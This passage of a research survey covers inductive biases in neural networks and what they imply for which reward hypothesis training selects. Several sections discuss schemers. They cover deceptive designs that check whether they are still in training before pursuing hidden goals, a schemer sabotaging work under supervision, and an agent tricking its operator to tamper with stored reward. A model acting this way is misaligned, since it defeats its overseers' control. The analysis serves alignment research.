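In the earlier example, hypothesis A took 100 bits to state and hypothesis B took 110, so length alone made A 1,024 times as probable. Suppose the program for A takes 2^20 steps, about a million, and the one for B takes 2^5, or 32. Levin's measure is then 100 + 20 = 120 for A and 110 + 5 = 115 for B. If each hypothesis is weighted by 2 to the power of minus this measure, B is 32 times as probable as A.

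Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, proposed a prior based on a search procedure called FAST, which works in phases. In phase i, FAST runs every program of up to i bits for 2^(i − |p|) steps, so each extra bit of length halves a program's time. B finishes in phase 115, which gives it exactly the 32 steps it needs. A gets only 2^15 steps in that phase and does not finish until phase 120. Each program first finishes in the phase whose number matches its value under Levin's measure.

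Schmidhuber's prior nevertheless ranks A above B. It multiplies a weight of 2^-i for the phase by a weight of 2^-|p| for the program, so it counts length twice. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) shows that a program's total weight is about 2^(−2|p|)/t. That is 2^-220 for A and 2^-225 for B, which makes A 32 times as probable. The paper's own variant, S_Kt, uses 2^-|p|/t and ranks B first, so two speed priors can rank the same fully specified programs differently.

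Both priors penalise extra running time lightly compared with extra length. A program that runs about a thousand times slower than another gets the same weight if it is ten bits shorter under S_Kt, or five bits shorter under Schmidhuber's prior. But a program's length is fixed, while its running time grows with the amount of data it has to reproduce. Suppose one reward hypothesis needs n steps to reproduce n rewards and another needs n². Under S_Kt, the odds shift towards the faster one by ten bits after a thousand rewards and by 20 bits after a million. Filan and colleagues prove more generally that, as data accumulate, programs much slower than the fastest one contribute a vanishing share of the total weight.

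Speed priors are also computable, unlike the Solomonoff prior, though not in a practical amount of time. Schmidhuber's prior takes exponential time to compute, and S_Kt takes doubly exponential time. S_Kt ignores slow explanations, but it predicts well when the data come from an efficient source. If a program can generate a sequence in polynomial time, the number of errors S_Kt makes grows only logarithmically with the sequence's length. Filan and colleagues also prove a bound for S_Kt when the source is random, but leave that case open for Schmidhuber's prior.

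### The depth of a forward pass

A forward pass is one run of a network from input to output. Each layer uses the previous layer's output, so the number of layers limits how many steps can run one after another. In his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of a network with 1,000 layers and fewer than 10,000 serial steps per input. In one pass, this network cannot compute a function that requires 20,000 serial steps.

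The depth limit differs from a speed prior. Levin's measure adds a small penalty for each doubling of the running time, whereas the depth limit adds no penalty to computations that fit within a forward pass and rules out any that need more layers. The network also spends the same time on easy and hard questions, because every input passes through all the layers.

A layer also performs thousands of operations at once, whereas Levin's measure counts every operation. Adding 2^20 numbers one after another takes about a million additions. A wide enough network could add the numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and finish after 20 rounds. A calculation with a million steps that each depend on the last can't be shortened this way. The limit therefore excludes long chains of dependent steps, but not every computation that needs many operations.

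Written-out reasoning loosens the limit. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token takes a new forward pass, which can use all the text written so far. If each pass allows 10,000 serial steps, then 1,000 tokens of reasoning allow up to ten million, provided the model can put the intermediate results into words.

Developers can restore part of the limit by capping the length of the reasoning or by subtracting a little reward for each token. A cap that leaves enough room for the hardest task leaves more than enough for all the easier ones. A per-token penalty applies to every task, which makes it more like a speed prior, but it rises much faster with length. Going from 1,000 tokens to 2,000 adds a thousand times the penalty for one token, while the doubling would add only one bit to Levin's measure. Neither method limits or penalises the steps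 inside each forward pass.

### Whether slowness matters when it costs no reward

Some researchers object to calling any of this a prior. They argue that training disfavours a slow computation only if its slowness lowers reward, so speed is one of the things that training selects for. Alex Mallen, who studies how training selects among possible motivations, agrees that this is true of penalties on the length of reasoning. But he replies that a network's depth sets a hard limit on serial computation whatever the reward is, and that SGD might also favour shorter chains of steps within that limit.

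The point about depth is correct, since a function that needs too many steps has a prior probability of zero and no reward can change that. But it separates two reward hypotheses only if one fits into the network and the other does not. If both fit, this view can distinguish them only through the suggestion about SGD, which Mallen offers as just a possibility. The Oxford group's measurements of P(f) cannot test that suggestion, because they record which answers a network gives, not how many layers it needs to reach them.

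If two models give the same answers but one writes 50 extra tokens each time, a penalty per token gives that model less reward in every episode. The pressure against it continues until training ends or the developers drop the penalty. A bias in the prior would favour the faster model even without a penalty, when both models earned the same reward. Carlsmith separates these two possibilities for simplicity as well as for speed.

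### Speed penalties and scheming

Alignment researchers became interested in speed because they worried about schemers, which are models that perform well in training so that they can later pursue a goal of their own. A schemer has to reason from its goal to the conclusion that it should do well in training, and then work out what doing well requires. A model that aims directly at what training rewards can skip this reasoning. Researchers therefore conjecture that a training process that penalized computation would select against schemers.

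*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, an anonymous 2022 post, examines the conjecture for three designs. All three include the information that they are in training and that there is a world outside it.

| Design | What it stores | What it does in each episode |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | A stand-in for the training goal | Pursues the stand-in |
| Simple deceptive | The simplest possible goal of its own | Works out that it must pass training, works out what training rewards, then pursues that |
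| Fast deceptive | Its own goal, the stand-in and a test for being in training | Runs the test, then pursues the stand-in if it is still in training |

The test might be to look for the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number published as a factoring challenge, on the theory that nobody could fake them during training. The fast deceptive design is slightly longer and slightly slower than the honest one, so neither a preference for short programs nor one for fast programs would select it. The simple deceptive design is shorter than the honest one but slower. Whether training favours it over the honest design depends on how much length counts against a design relative to running time, or on whether storing a fact counts against it more than working the fact out again in every episode.

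The post's author guesses that storing takes less computation than searching, because a search has to consider several wrong candidates before it finds the right one. Chess programs provide some support, since a few years of improvements to their stored rules of thumb help as much as an enormous increase in computing power. The author calls the intuition vague and asks for better evidence.

Levin's exchange rate leads to the opposite conclusion. Suppose the stand-in takes 50 bits to store and the simplest goal takes almost none. The simple deceptive design then keeps its advantage unless working out the stand-in makes it 2^50 (about a quadrillion) times slower. The proposal therefore requires a much harsher penalty on time than either of the speed priors described above.

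A cap on computation could be strict enough to favour the honest design. The post proposes giving the model only a few passes through the network per action, and allowing more only if it cannot yet do the task well. Both deceptive designs use the honest design's strategy for the task and need extra time for strategic reasoning, so the honest design should succeed first. This works only if the number of passes grows in small steps. If one increase allows more time than the strategic reasoning takes, honest and deceptive models become possible at the same time.

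Memory weakens the effect further. A model that keeps notes between episodes can work out once that it should do well in training, write this down and look it up afterwards. This spreads the computation needed for the reasoning over all the episodes, and the post accepts that there may be no effective speed prior left. It recommends that developers avoid giving models such memory.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher whose conversations with the author led to the post, doubts that training can penalise slow computation strongly without hurting performance too much. As networks get larger, their performance on new examples often improves, then gets worse until they are just large enough to fit the training data, and then improves again. Choosing the smallest network that fits would mean choosing one at the worst point. This objection uses size as a stand-in for speed, so it has less force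 against a limit on depth or on written reasoning. Hubinger has also argued that the fastest way to handle many different tasks may be a program that searches for strategies, and such a search would not necessarily select fast ones.

Even if the proposal succeeded completely, it would not settle which reward hypothesis a network learns. The honest design pursues any stand-in that works in training, and the camera's reading is one. Pursuing it directly requires no strategic reasoning about training, so a speed penalty would have no such reasoning to remove. The author concedes the general point that the simplest goal that performs well in training may still lead to bad behavior elsewhere.

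Carlsmith examines how much extra computation a schemer's reasoning would take. He reports that the people most worried about schemers tend to expect it to take little, because a capable model could easily notice that doing well in training serves its goal. He finds it plausible that reaching this conclusion takes little computation, but less plausible that deciding when to act on the hidden goal does. If people monitor a model closely and set traps for it, the model has to check each apparent opportunity carefully and cannot simply reuse an earlier answer. Sabotaging its work while under supervision would take even more reasoning.

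His rough estimate compares this extra computation with the parameters saved by having a simpler goal. In the network with 10,000 serial steps, ten steps of strategic reasoning use about 0.1% of the computation. He assumes that representing a concept such as honesty takes at most 0.0001% of the parameters in a trillion-parameter model. He concludes that the disadvantage in speed probably outweighs the advantage in simplicity. He also thinks that both may matter less than other choices, such as how much room a model gets for written reasoning or when training stops.

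The two percentages measure different things, so comparing them requires a conversion rate that nobody has measured. The depth limit also complicates the estimate. If a task needs only 6,000 of the 10,000 steps, ten more carry no penalty, and a network may be able to do the strategic reasoning in parallel with the task. Carlsmith mentions parallel processing and memory as reasons why his calculation may not apply to other architectures. A model could also store the conclusion that it should do well in training, but this would use parameters and so make the model's description longer instead of its computation slower.

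### A prior that penalizes memory

Developers can influence a neural network's inductive bias only indirectly, whereas the designers of an idealized Bayesian agent can specify its prior explicitly. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) did so in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* to change which reward hypothesis the agent would adopt.

Their agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent tries to maximize only the current episode's reward. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps give zero reward. By the time the agent's output can affect the outside world, its rewards for the episode are already fixed, so it should have no reason to seek power there.

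This reasoning fails if the agent is wrong about where reward comes from. It may believe that reward is the number the operator gives, or the number the computer has stored. If nobody has ever tampered with the computer's memory, both beliefs fit the whole history, just as both the box and the camera do. An agent with the second belief might try to trick the operator into starting something outside the room that would later change the stored number.

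Cohen and colleagues respond by reducing the prior weight of the second account. Each of the agent's world models is a simple computer with two memory tapes. Between episodes it can use a tape of unlimited length, but during an episode it can use only a short tape of ℓ cells. The prior multiplies the model's weight by β^ℓ, where β is a number between 0 and 1. A model in which reward depends only on the room can put off simulating the outside world until after the episode, when the unlimited tape is available. But if the agent's actions affect reward through events outside, the model must compute those events before it can output the reward, which requires cells on the short tape.

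Suppose the account based on the stored number has a program 30 bits shorter than its rival but needs five more cells. If β is 1/2, each cell adds one bit to the penalty and the stored-number account leads by 25 bits. If β is 2^-10, each cell adds ten bits and it trails by 20. Changing β changes what counts as complex, so the designers can reverse the ranking without any new observation. The prior penalises memory used during an episode, not running time, though the team describes it as a descendant of the speed priors.

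The safety theorem rests on the Space Requirements Assumption. It holds that if a world model is accurate enough and makes reward depend on what the agent's actions cause outside the room, it needs more memory during an episode than the true world model does. Under this assumption, the probability that the agent eventually settles permanently on harmless models approaches 1 as β approaches 0. The theorem does not provide a safe value of β, and the agent may hold dangerous models for some time before it settles. The agent is also far too demanding to build, because it has to consider an enormous class of possible worlds.

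The team offers some preliminary evidence for the assumption. It took ten control tasks from a public leaderboard, such as balancing a pole or landing a spacecraft, and found the smallest network that scored above the median on each. The team measured memory by the width of that network's widest layer, which ranged from 8 units for a task with three state variables to 1,600 for one with 24. However, two walking tasks with 24 variables each needed 400 and 1,600 units, so the number of variables is not the only factor. The tasks are also unrelated to each other, whereas the assumption is about adding an outside world to a room that the agent already has to model. A trend across ten tasks also cannot establish a claim about every accurate model.

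Cohen had earlier invited objections to a draft in an online discussion, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*. The draft penalized computation time, but one objection also applies to penalizing memory. The operator may think about what will happen after leaving the room, and those thoughts may affect the reward. To predict the operator accurately, even a harmless model might have to simulate some outside events during the episode. David Krueger, an AI researcher, suggested that a dangerous model could reuse this simulation for its own predictions about the outside world. Cohen answered that the operator would not imagine everything the dangerous model needs to know, so that model would still need some extra computation.

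This answer may be weaker now that the penalty is on memory. Unlike time, memory cells can be reused, so the extra simulation might take longer without needing a longer tape. If even one accurate dangerous model needs no more cells than the true one, lowering β does not put it at a disadvantage.

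## The view that the bias depends on architecture and order of learning

According to the last two views, ordinary networks more or less closely follow a single scale for ranking functions, either program length or running time. Other researchers doubt that any such scale exists. They think a network's components, its training settings and the order in which it learns things together determine which functions it favours, and that "simple" is a loose word for whatever functions the common designs favour. If they are right, nobody can say which reward hypothesis training favours without specifying the network and the training procedure.

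### How a network's components set its bias

Some of the best evidence comes from untrained networks. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) gave many kinds of network random parameters, fed each one a regular grid of points and measured the complexity of the resulting pattern of outputs in three ways: how fast the outputs vary from point to point, what order of polynomial is needed to describe them, and how well Lempel-Ziv compression shortens them.

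The results depended mainly on the activation function, the nonlinear rule that each unit applies to its total input. ReLU, the best-known activation function, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Virtually all the random ReLU networks computed simple functions, regardless of their depth or the size of their weights. With tanh or a sine wave, complexity rose sharply with depth and weight size. This agrees with the Oxford group's finding that widely spread weights weaken the simplicity bias of tanh networks.

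Residual connections, which let a signal skip past a layer, pushed every kind of network towards some of the lowest levels of complexity. Layer normalization, which rescales a network's internal values to a standard range, removed the effect of weight size. Multiplying internal signals together raised complexity. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, do this in their attention layers. Adding more units per layer made no difference to complexity.

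The team also built a network with no bias toward any frequency. It outputs a weighted sum of sine waves, with the weights as its parameters. When the parameters are random, the output looks like white noise. Gradient descent can train this network, but it is useless in practice because fitting the training points doesn't improve its predictions between them.

This network is an extreme case, and it appears to break a condition of the simplicity-bias bound, which requires many more parameter settings than functions. The tanh networks are stronger evidence because they are ordinary networks, and changing one setting alters how strongly they favour simple functions. Engineers adopted ReLU, residual connections and normalization largely by trial and error, so the simplicity bias of today's networks may partly reflect which designs researchers chose to keep.

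### Four narrower kinds of simplicity

Researchers have proposed several measures that are narrower than program length. One is frequency. A sum of waves can approximate any reasonable function, and Teney and colleagues score a function by the average frequency of its waves, weighted by their size:

C(f) = Σ k·a(k) / Σ a(k),

where a(k) is the size of the wave with frequency k. A network with a spectral bias fits the slow waves in its data before the fast ones. Strictly, the term refers to this order of learning during training, whereas *Neural Redshift* describes a similar preference in random networks.

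Suppose the training data are eight evenly spaced points on a wave that completes one cycle. A wave that completes nine cycles over the same interval passes through the same points. A learner with a low-frequency bias picks the first wave, because the second has nine times its frequency. The programs that generate the two waves differ by a single digit, so program length barely distinguishes them.

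Sensitivity measures how often a function's output changes when one part of its input changes. For a function of several bits, it is the number of bits that would each change the output if flipped alone, averaged over all inputs. A function that copies its first bit has a sensitivity of 1. The majority vote of seven bits has a sensitivity of about 2.2, because a single vote usually doesn't decide the result. The parity of seven bits has a sensitivity of 7, the highest possible. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one item at a time. Transformers favoured functions of lower sensitivity than LSTMs did, both with random weights and after training.

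A third measure, the entropy of a function's outputs, depends only on how evenly they split between 0 and 1. If p is the share of ones, the entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

A function that always outputs 0 has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that outputs 1 on a single input out of 128 has an entropy of about 0.07 bits. A function that copies the first input bit and one that computes parity both output 1 on half of the inputs, so both have the maximum entropy of 1 bit, although parity is far more sensitive to changes in the input. A function with low entropy always has a fairly short description, because one can list the inputs that give the rarer output, but many functions with short descriptions have high entropy. The Oxford group also tested targets with equal numbers of zeros and ones, and networks still learned the simpler targets better, which indicates that low entropy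 is at most part of the bias.

The fourth notion of simplicity concerns the statistics of the data and the order in which a network learns to use them. For a set of images, the first-order statistics are the average values of each pixel, and the second-order statistics describe how pairs of pixels vary together. For text, they are the frequencies of single tokens and of pairs of tokens. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) tested the idea that networks learn to use the low-order statistics first in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*.

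In their theoretical argument, a network's average error is a sum of terms, each the product of a statistic of the data and a measure of the error's curvature near the average input. The terms of order n also carry a factor of roughly 1/n!, so the low-order terms dominate at the start of training, and the higher-order terms can matter only after the network has adjusted to the lower ones.

The experiments used two kinds of images. For the first, the team made the smallest edits that would give pictures of airplanes, for example, the low-order statistics of trucks. A network that relies on those statistics should classify the edited pictures as trucks. For the second, the team generated images that had the low-order statistics of a given class but were otherwise as random as possible. Such a network should still assign these images to that class.

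Networks passed both tests early in training and failed them later. When the team edited only the distribution of each pixel's values, all the image models assigned the pictures to the new class between roughly 16 and 4,000 training steps, with a peak at about 500. On artificial text that matched only the frequencies of tokens or of token pairs, the error of EleutherAI's Pythia language models also fell and then rose. It fell again later in training, because the models had learned to pick up the pattern from the preceding text.

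This is good evidence about the order of learning, but it does not show what a network relies on at the end of training. A network that relies on simple statistics after 500 steps relies on much more after 50,000. But if a crude statistic predicts reward perfectly, the network may never learn to use anything more complex.

### Parity as a test case

These measures roughly agree on most functions, so they are hard to tell apart, but they disagree sharply on parity. Parity has a very short program, so it should be one of the most probable functions if networks favour short programs. It also has maximal sensitivity and entropy, so it should be one of the least probable if networks favour low values of either.

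Paren (2026) reports the most detailed recent test in *Sometimes less is more*. He trained a small transformer and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain stack of layers, to compute the parity of a hidden half of their input bits. With 16 input bits, the network has to learn which eight determine the answer. There are 12,870 possibilities, so specifying the right one takes about 14 bits on top of the short parity program.

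Both networks learned the 16-bit task perfectly from 8,000 examples, about an eighth of the 65,536 possible inputs. A table that gives the right answer on the training inputs and 0 on all others would fit the same examples. Its average sensitivity is below 2, compared with 8 for the parity, and its entropy is about a third of a bit, compared with 1. However, its shortest description is more than 10,000 bits long, because it has to record which inputs were in the training set. A bias towards low sensitivity or low entropy alone would therefore favour the table, while a bias towards short programs would favour the parity, which is what both networks computed.

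The rest of the experiment fits the short-program view much less well. Going from 16 input bits to 18 adds only two bits to the description of the target. Yet with 8,000 examples and the same amount of training, the transformer's accuracy on new inputs fell to 75.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. With 22 input bits it reached only 70.2%, even after much longer training on 240,000 examples. An ideal learner that weighed parities by description length could find the right one from a few dozen examples, since each example rules out about half of the remaining parities.

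Parity is probably hard to learn because of the search. A network that has found only some of the relevant bits still predicts the answer no better than chance, so gradient descent has almost no slope to follow until it is close to the solution. Experiments on trained networks alone therefore cannot show how much of parity's difficulty comes from the prior over functions and how much from the search.

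More training data sometimes lowered the transformer's accuracy. The table shows its percentage accuracy on the 18-bit task after either a fixed 10,000 training steps or 1.25 steps per training example.

| Training examples | 10,000 steps: training | 10,000 steps: new inputs | Scaled steps: training | Scaled steps: new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3 | 53.7 | 81.7 | 49.4 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 75.7 | 86.7 | 70.5 |
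| 24,000 | 59.4 | 54.9 | 79.2 | 61.0 |
| 80,000 | 50.6 | 50.1 | 100 | 100 |
| 240,000 | not tested | not tested | 100 | 100 |

When trained on 2,400 examples for 10,000 steps, the transformer memorized the answers. With 80,000 examples, it could not fit even the training data in 10,000 steps, though it learned the parity perfectly when trained ten times as long. The target function and its description length are the same in every case, so what the trained network computes depends on the amount of data and the length of training. Paren describes the slowdown as an effect on the speed of optimization and does not claim that more data lowers the accuracy a transformer could eventually reach.

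The two architectures also failed in different ways. When some of the training labels were wrong, the transformer tended to learn the parity anyway, while the MLP often memorized the errors. When the labels were clean, the MLP did better on large parities and reliably learned 22-bit ones from 80,000 examples in 10,000 steps. As this view predicts, two common architectures differed in how readily they learned a rule instead of memorizing answers. But the transformer also had about 35 times as many parameters, a different learning rate and more regularization, so the architecture may not account for the whole difference.

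Another of his experiments is closer to the problem of reward. The data contained five weak features, each a small parity that matched the label 60% of the time, and one strong feature that always matched it. Both networks fitted about 99.9% of the 8,000 training examples, but they had trouble using the strong feature once it had ten or more bits. They relied instead on the weak features, which were easier to learn, and on memorization, even though the strong feature offered a short and perfectly accurate explanation.

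Errors in the inputs cause a different problem from errors in the labels. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) reports that LSTMs generally failed to learn Boolean functions from inputs with random errors, while transformers succeeded on some functions and failed on others. It attributes the transformers' failures to a bias toward low-sensitivity functions and calls their success on parities of a few bits somewhat deceptive.

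Such a failure can arise if, for example, each input bit has a 20% chance of being wrong and the target is 1 only when four particular bits are all 1. When those bits read 1111, all four are correct only 41% of the time (0.8⁴), so always answering 0 makes the fewest errors. A learner biased toward insensitive functions will learn this constant function. This cannot happen with parity, because the parity of the noisy bits is still right slightly more often than wrong. The best guess then has the same sensitivity as the target, so success on parity is weak evidence of how a transformer would do on other functions.

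### Changing the activation function

If the bias comes from a network's components, researchers should be able to change it by swapping one. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, did this by searching for the activation function that best suits each dataset. They represented the function as about 50 points joined by straight lines, which let it take almost any shape. An inner loop trained a network with the function fixed. An outer loop adjusted the points so that the next network, trained from new random weights, would do better on unseen examples.

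The search barely improved image classification. When it started from ReLU, it ended close to GeLU, a smoothed version of ReLU already in wide use. On clock-face addition, the standard example of grokking, networks with the new function learned about ten times faster, and the long delay before they generalized almost disappeared. Across 22 such algorithmic tasks, a single shared activation function averaged 61.5% accuracy, compared with 19.9% for ReLU.

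On tabular data, such as electricity records, and on regression tasks, the gains came from learning more complex functions. Changing the activation function also changed which of two equally predictive image features the networks used. The optimizer stayed the same throughout, so SGD cannot be the sole source of the preference for simple functions.

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) extended the method from these small MLPs to transformers in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, replacing the nonlinear functions in both the attention and the MLP layers. They tuned the replacements on one task, froze them and trained new models from scratch on the same task and on others. Models learned four-digit addition and nested clock arithmetic two to three times faster. Few of these gains carried over to other tasks, where many of the tuned designs did worse than a standard transformer.

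The gains on language were much smaller than on arithmetic. On a collection of children's stories, the best tuned designs changed the accuracy of next-token predictions by between −0.1 and 2.4 percentage points, mostly by less than one. These small gains carried over between datasets and were somewhat larger for computer code than for prose. Standard transformers therefore seem to have a bias close to what language requires but far from what arithmetic requires.

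The arithmetic results support the claim that no single bias suits every task. But the choice of component made little difference in language models, which are the basis of the agents whose reward hypotheses matter most. Teney and colleagues note that their models were tiny by current standards and that the effects of architecture may vanish with more data. They also accept that a simplicity bias works well on average.

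### How long training keeps a trace of its starting weights

Even if the components fix the prior over functions, training may not preserve it. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-layer image network on CIFAR-10, varying only the scale of its random starting weights, from 0.1 to 2.5. They then measured how much the scale affected test accuracy after training.

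Networks trained with plain SGD, a low learning rate (the size of each step) and batches of 128 images ranged in test accuracy from about 85% with the smallest starting weights to under 59% with the largest, a gap of 26.5 percentage points. All of them fitted more than 99.5% of the training images. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 left the gap essentially unchanged. Under the same conditions, the gap was 4.3 points for Adam, 4.7 for its variant AdamW and 4.0 for a newer optimizer called Muon. The gap fell to zero with a well-tuned version of SGD that used larger steps, momentum, weight decay and altered copies of the images.

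The team explains this by how fast training wears away the starting conditions. For plain SGD the relevant quantity is

T = (1/b) Σ η²,

where b is the number of images in a batch, η is the learning rate, and the sum runs over all the steps. Because η enters squared, steps ten times larger raise T a hundredfold, whereas 5,000 passes instead of 300 raise it only about seventeenfold. In practice, the tenfold increase cut the spread from 22.8 points to 9.7 with batches of 16 images, but only from 26.5 to 23.8 with batches of 128. Weight decay has its own clock, and adding enough of it to the larger steps reduced the spread to 0.3 points for both batch sizes.

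Das and colleagues conclude that a trained network's bias is the architecture's prior after training has filtered it. Their experiment clearly shows that one architecture, trained on the same data to nearly the same fit, can learn functions that behave very differently on new images. It is less clear that the starting weights imposed different priors, because these networks use batch normalization, which should make a random network's function depend very little on the scale of its weights. Larger weights also make each training step proportionally smaller, so slower learning may explain part of the difference in behavior.

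A spread of zero also means only that average accuracy no longer depends on the starting scale. Two networks with the same accuracy can still classify individual images differently, and can differ even more on inputs unlike any in the test set. A training procedure could therefore remove every effect of initialization on accuracy and still leave some runs predicting reward from the box and others predicting it from the camera.

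### High and low path dependence

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the transcript of a talk, Hubinger describes two ways training could work. Under low path dependence, similar training runs arrive at essentially the same solution, the simplest by some measure, whatever happened early on. Under high path dependence, runs can arrive at very different models, depending on what each network learned first and what it could build from there. The distinction depends on whether the path affects how the model behaves outside its training data.

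Hubinger found evidence for both high and low path dependence, which he treated as ends of a continuum. As evidence for high path dependence, researchers had fine-tuned many copies of BERT, an early language model, on the same data, and some copies handled new kinds of examples in completely different ways. In reinforcement learning, one run may succeed while another with the same setup learns almost nothing. As evidence for low path dependence, networks that grok end up with the exact algorithm however long they spent on something else, and the Oxford group found that SGD and random sampling produce similar functions. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence but considered both possible.

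Newer results suggest that the answer depends on the training procedure. Networks trained using SGD with a low learning rate depend strongly on their initialization, while those trained with Adam depend on it only weakly. Paren found that the order of the data matters too. On a fixed training budget, his transformer did best when it spent the first 90% of training on a tenth of the examples and then switched to all of them. Belrose and colleagues observed much the same order of learning across architectures. This fits an intermediate case that Hubinger also mentions, in which early training predicts the outcome but similar runs still agree.

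Under low path dependence, one can compare reward hypotheses by comparing finished networks. If the distal model is ten bits shorter than the proximal one and training follows a prior of 2^-K, only about one run in a thousand should end with the proximal model. Under high path dependence, Hubinger also asks how many separate changes a network must go through to become each kind of model, and how much each change improves its performance. Gradient descent tends to take the steps with the largest immediate gain, and a long chain of necessary steps gives the network more chances to develop in a different way first.

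Suppose a network learns to read the camera's number early, because this immediately improves its predictions of reward, and only later learns enough about the room to represent the box. By then its predictions are already correct, so training exerts hardly any pressure to switch to the box, and most runs could end with the proximal model despite its ten extra bits. A network that has already learned from text what a good outcome is might instead attach reward to that concept before it has learned anything about its own sensors. Weight decay exerts some continuing pressure towards smaller solutions, as in grokking, but nobody has shown that this is enough to replace one working reward hypothesis with another.

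Arguments that count only the bits in the finished solutions leave out the effects of architecture and order of learning. They are reliable to the extent that path dependence is low, and path dependence seems to vary with settings that developers choose for other reasons.

### Whether the bias has anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity

Hubinger and Nora Belrose, who led the work on statistics of increasing complexity, disagreed about this publicly in 2023. In the online forum essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Belrose (2023) argued that gradient descent favours the simplest solution that performs well, and so would tend to remove a model's secret plans. She explained in the comments that by "simple" she meant something like low frequency, and added that a simplicity prior looked like good news for alignment.

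Hubinger replied on 6 October that he definitely disagreed. He thinks an actual simplicity prior would favour schemers, and wrote that "essentially all of my hope" for the inductive biases of networks rests on their not resembling one. Belrose answered on 10 October that she had never meant the Solomonoff prior. She was still studying in what sense networks favour simple functions, but "would be shocked if it has anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity."

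Belrose and Hubinger were partly discussing different biases, since a bias towards low frequencies could be good news even if a bias towards short programs would be bad. Belrose's prediction now looks too strong. In small networks, a function's probability falls with its compressed length about as fast as a 2^-K prior requires, and networks that recover a 16-bit parity from an eighth of its inputs are not simply choosing the smoothest function that fits. Hubinger's hope looks somewhat better supported, because a Solomonoff predictor would show nothing like the steep rise in difficulty from 16 bits to 18.

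The dispute may matter less than it seems if the different measures of simplicity usually agree. *Neural Redshift* reports that frequency, polynomial order and compressibility were closely correlated across random networks. Paren lists half a dozen definitions of simplicity from the literature and observes that each measures, in some way, how much information it takes to describe a function. He expects them to be highly correlated in practice, except on carefully constructed functions. This is plausible for most structured data, since a function that varies slowly has few details to record and one that is nearly constant has few exceptions. Parity is a constructed function on which the measures disagree.

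A measure can correlate strongly with program length across many functions and still put two similar functions in the opposite order. Suppose the program lengths of a collection of functions have a standard deviation of 100 bits, and another measure has a correlation of 0.9 with them. Estimates of program length based on that measure would typically be wrong by about 44 bits. That is accurate enough to tell a smooth function from noise, but far too coarse to rank two reward hypotheses that differ by ten bits, which the two measures could easily put in opposite orders.

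## The view that reward matters more than simplicity

A ten-bit difference in complexity between two reward hypotheses matters only if complexity affects which one training selects. Reinforcement learning raises reward, whether or not the resulting network is simple. Some alignment researchers therefore ask first how much reward each kind of model would earn, and use simplicity only to choose between models that would earn the same amount.

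### Two roles for simplicity

In his report on scheming, Carlsmith distinguishes two ways simplicity could matter. Simplicity may help a model earn reward, in which case training selects simple models for the same reason it selects any successful model. Or training may favour simple models even when their simplicity brings no extra reward.

He illustrates both readings with a schemer whose goal takes fewer parameters to store than the goal its developers intended. On the first reading, the network can use the freed parameters to get better at its tasks, and training selects the schemer because it earns more reward. On the second, the schemer and the intended model earn the same reward, and training still selects the schemer.

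The readings lead to different predictions when a network has spare parameters. If the proximal model takes 1,000 fewer parameters to store than the distal one, the saving could raise reward in a small network that needs every parameter. It would add nothing in a network with a million idle parameters, so there the proximal model would have an advantage only if training favours simplicity for its own sake.

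Carlsmith leans towards the first reading because everyone agrees that training selects for reward. He compares the problem to predicting which house someone will buy when they are looking very hard for the cheapest one but also have other tastes that nobody understands well. He would base his prediction on price. Hubinger told him that the two readings are two views of the same question, since one can compare rewards while holding the inductive bias fixed or compare biases while holding performance fixed. Carlsmith was not convinced that this makes them equally useful for prediction.

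As possible evidence for a separate criterion, he mentions networks that stop making errors on their training data but do badly on new examples until they are trained for longer. Training error cannot explain the later improvement, because it was already zero. But a network that classifies every example correctly can still lower its loss by becoming more confident, so there may still have been a training signal.

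When nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, both reward hypotheses earn the same reward, so the first reading doesn't predict which one the network learns. It does make a prediction if the reward is slightly flawed. Suppose a smear on the lens sometimes makes the camera read too high. An agent that pursues the box's number might wipe the lens, while one that pursues the camera's reading would leave the smear alone and earn more. If this happens often enough in training, the extra reward could outweigh a sizeable advantage in simplicity.

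### The behavioral selection model

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) develops this approach into a general method. Its unit of analysis is the cognitive pattern, which is any computation inside a network that influences the network's actions. One example is a circuit that makes a robot grab trash when it sees some. If grabbing trash brings reward, reinforcement learning strengthens the circuit, giving it more influence over later behavior. A motivation is a cognitive pattern that supports whatever actions it predicts will lead to a particular result, even one as simple as closing an open bracket. Mallen and Shlegeris use motivations to predict behavior and do not claim that a network contains any part structured like a goal.

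The main example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a reward model, a second network that grades answers. A motivation's fitness depends on what a competent agent with that motivation would do and how much those actions would increase the motivation's influence after training. Wanting to pass only the correct tests is not maximally fit, because an agent could get more reward by also satisfying faulty tests and pleasing the reward model. The motivations that developers intend are therefore usually at some disadvantage when the reward is flawed.

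Three kinds of motivation can be maximally fit in this example:

- A reward-seeker pursues reward itself, which is the only thing that gives a pattern influence in the example.
- A schemer pursues something that it can get only by keeping its influence after training, such as power in the long run, and so it also tries to earn reward.
- A mixture of narrower motives can earn full reward if each motive works in its own context. An agent might care about passing tests when it writes code and about pleasing the user when it chats.

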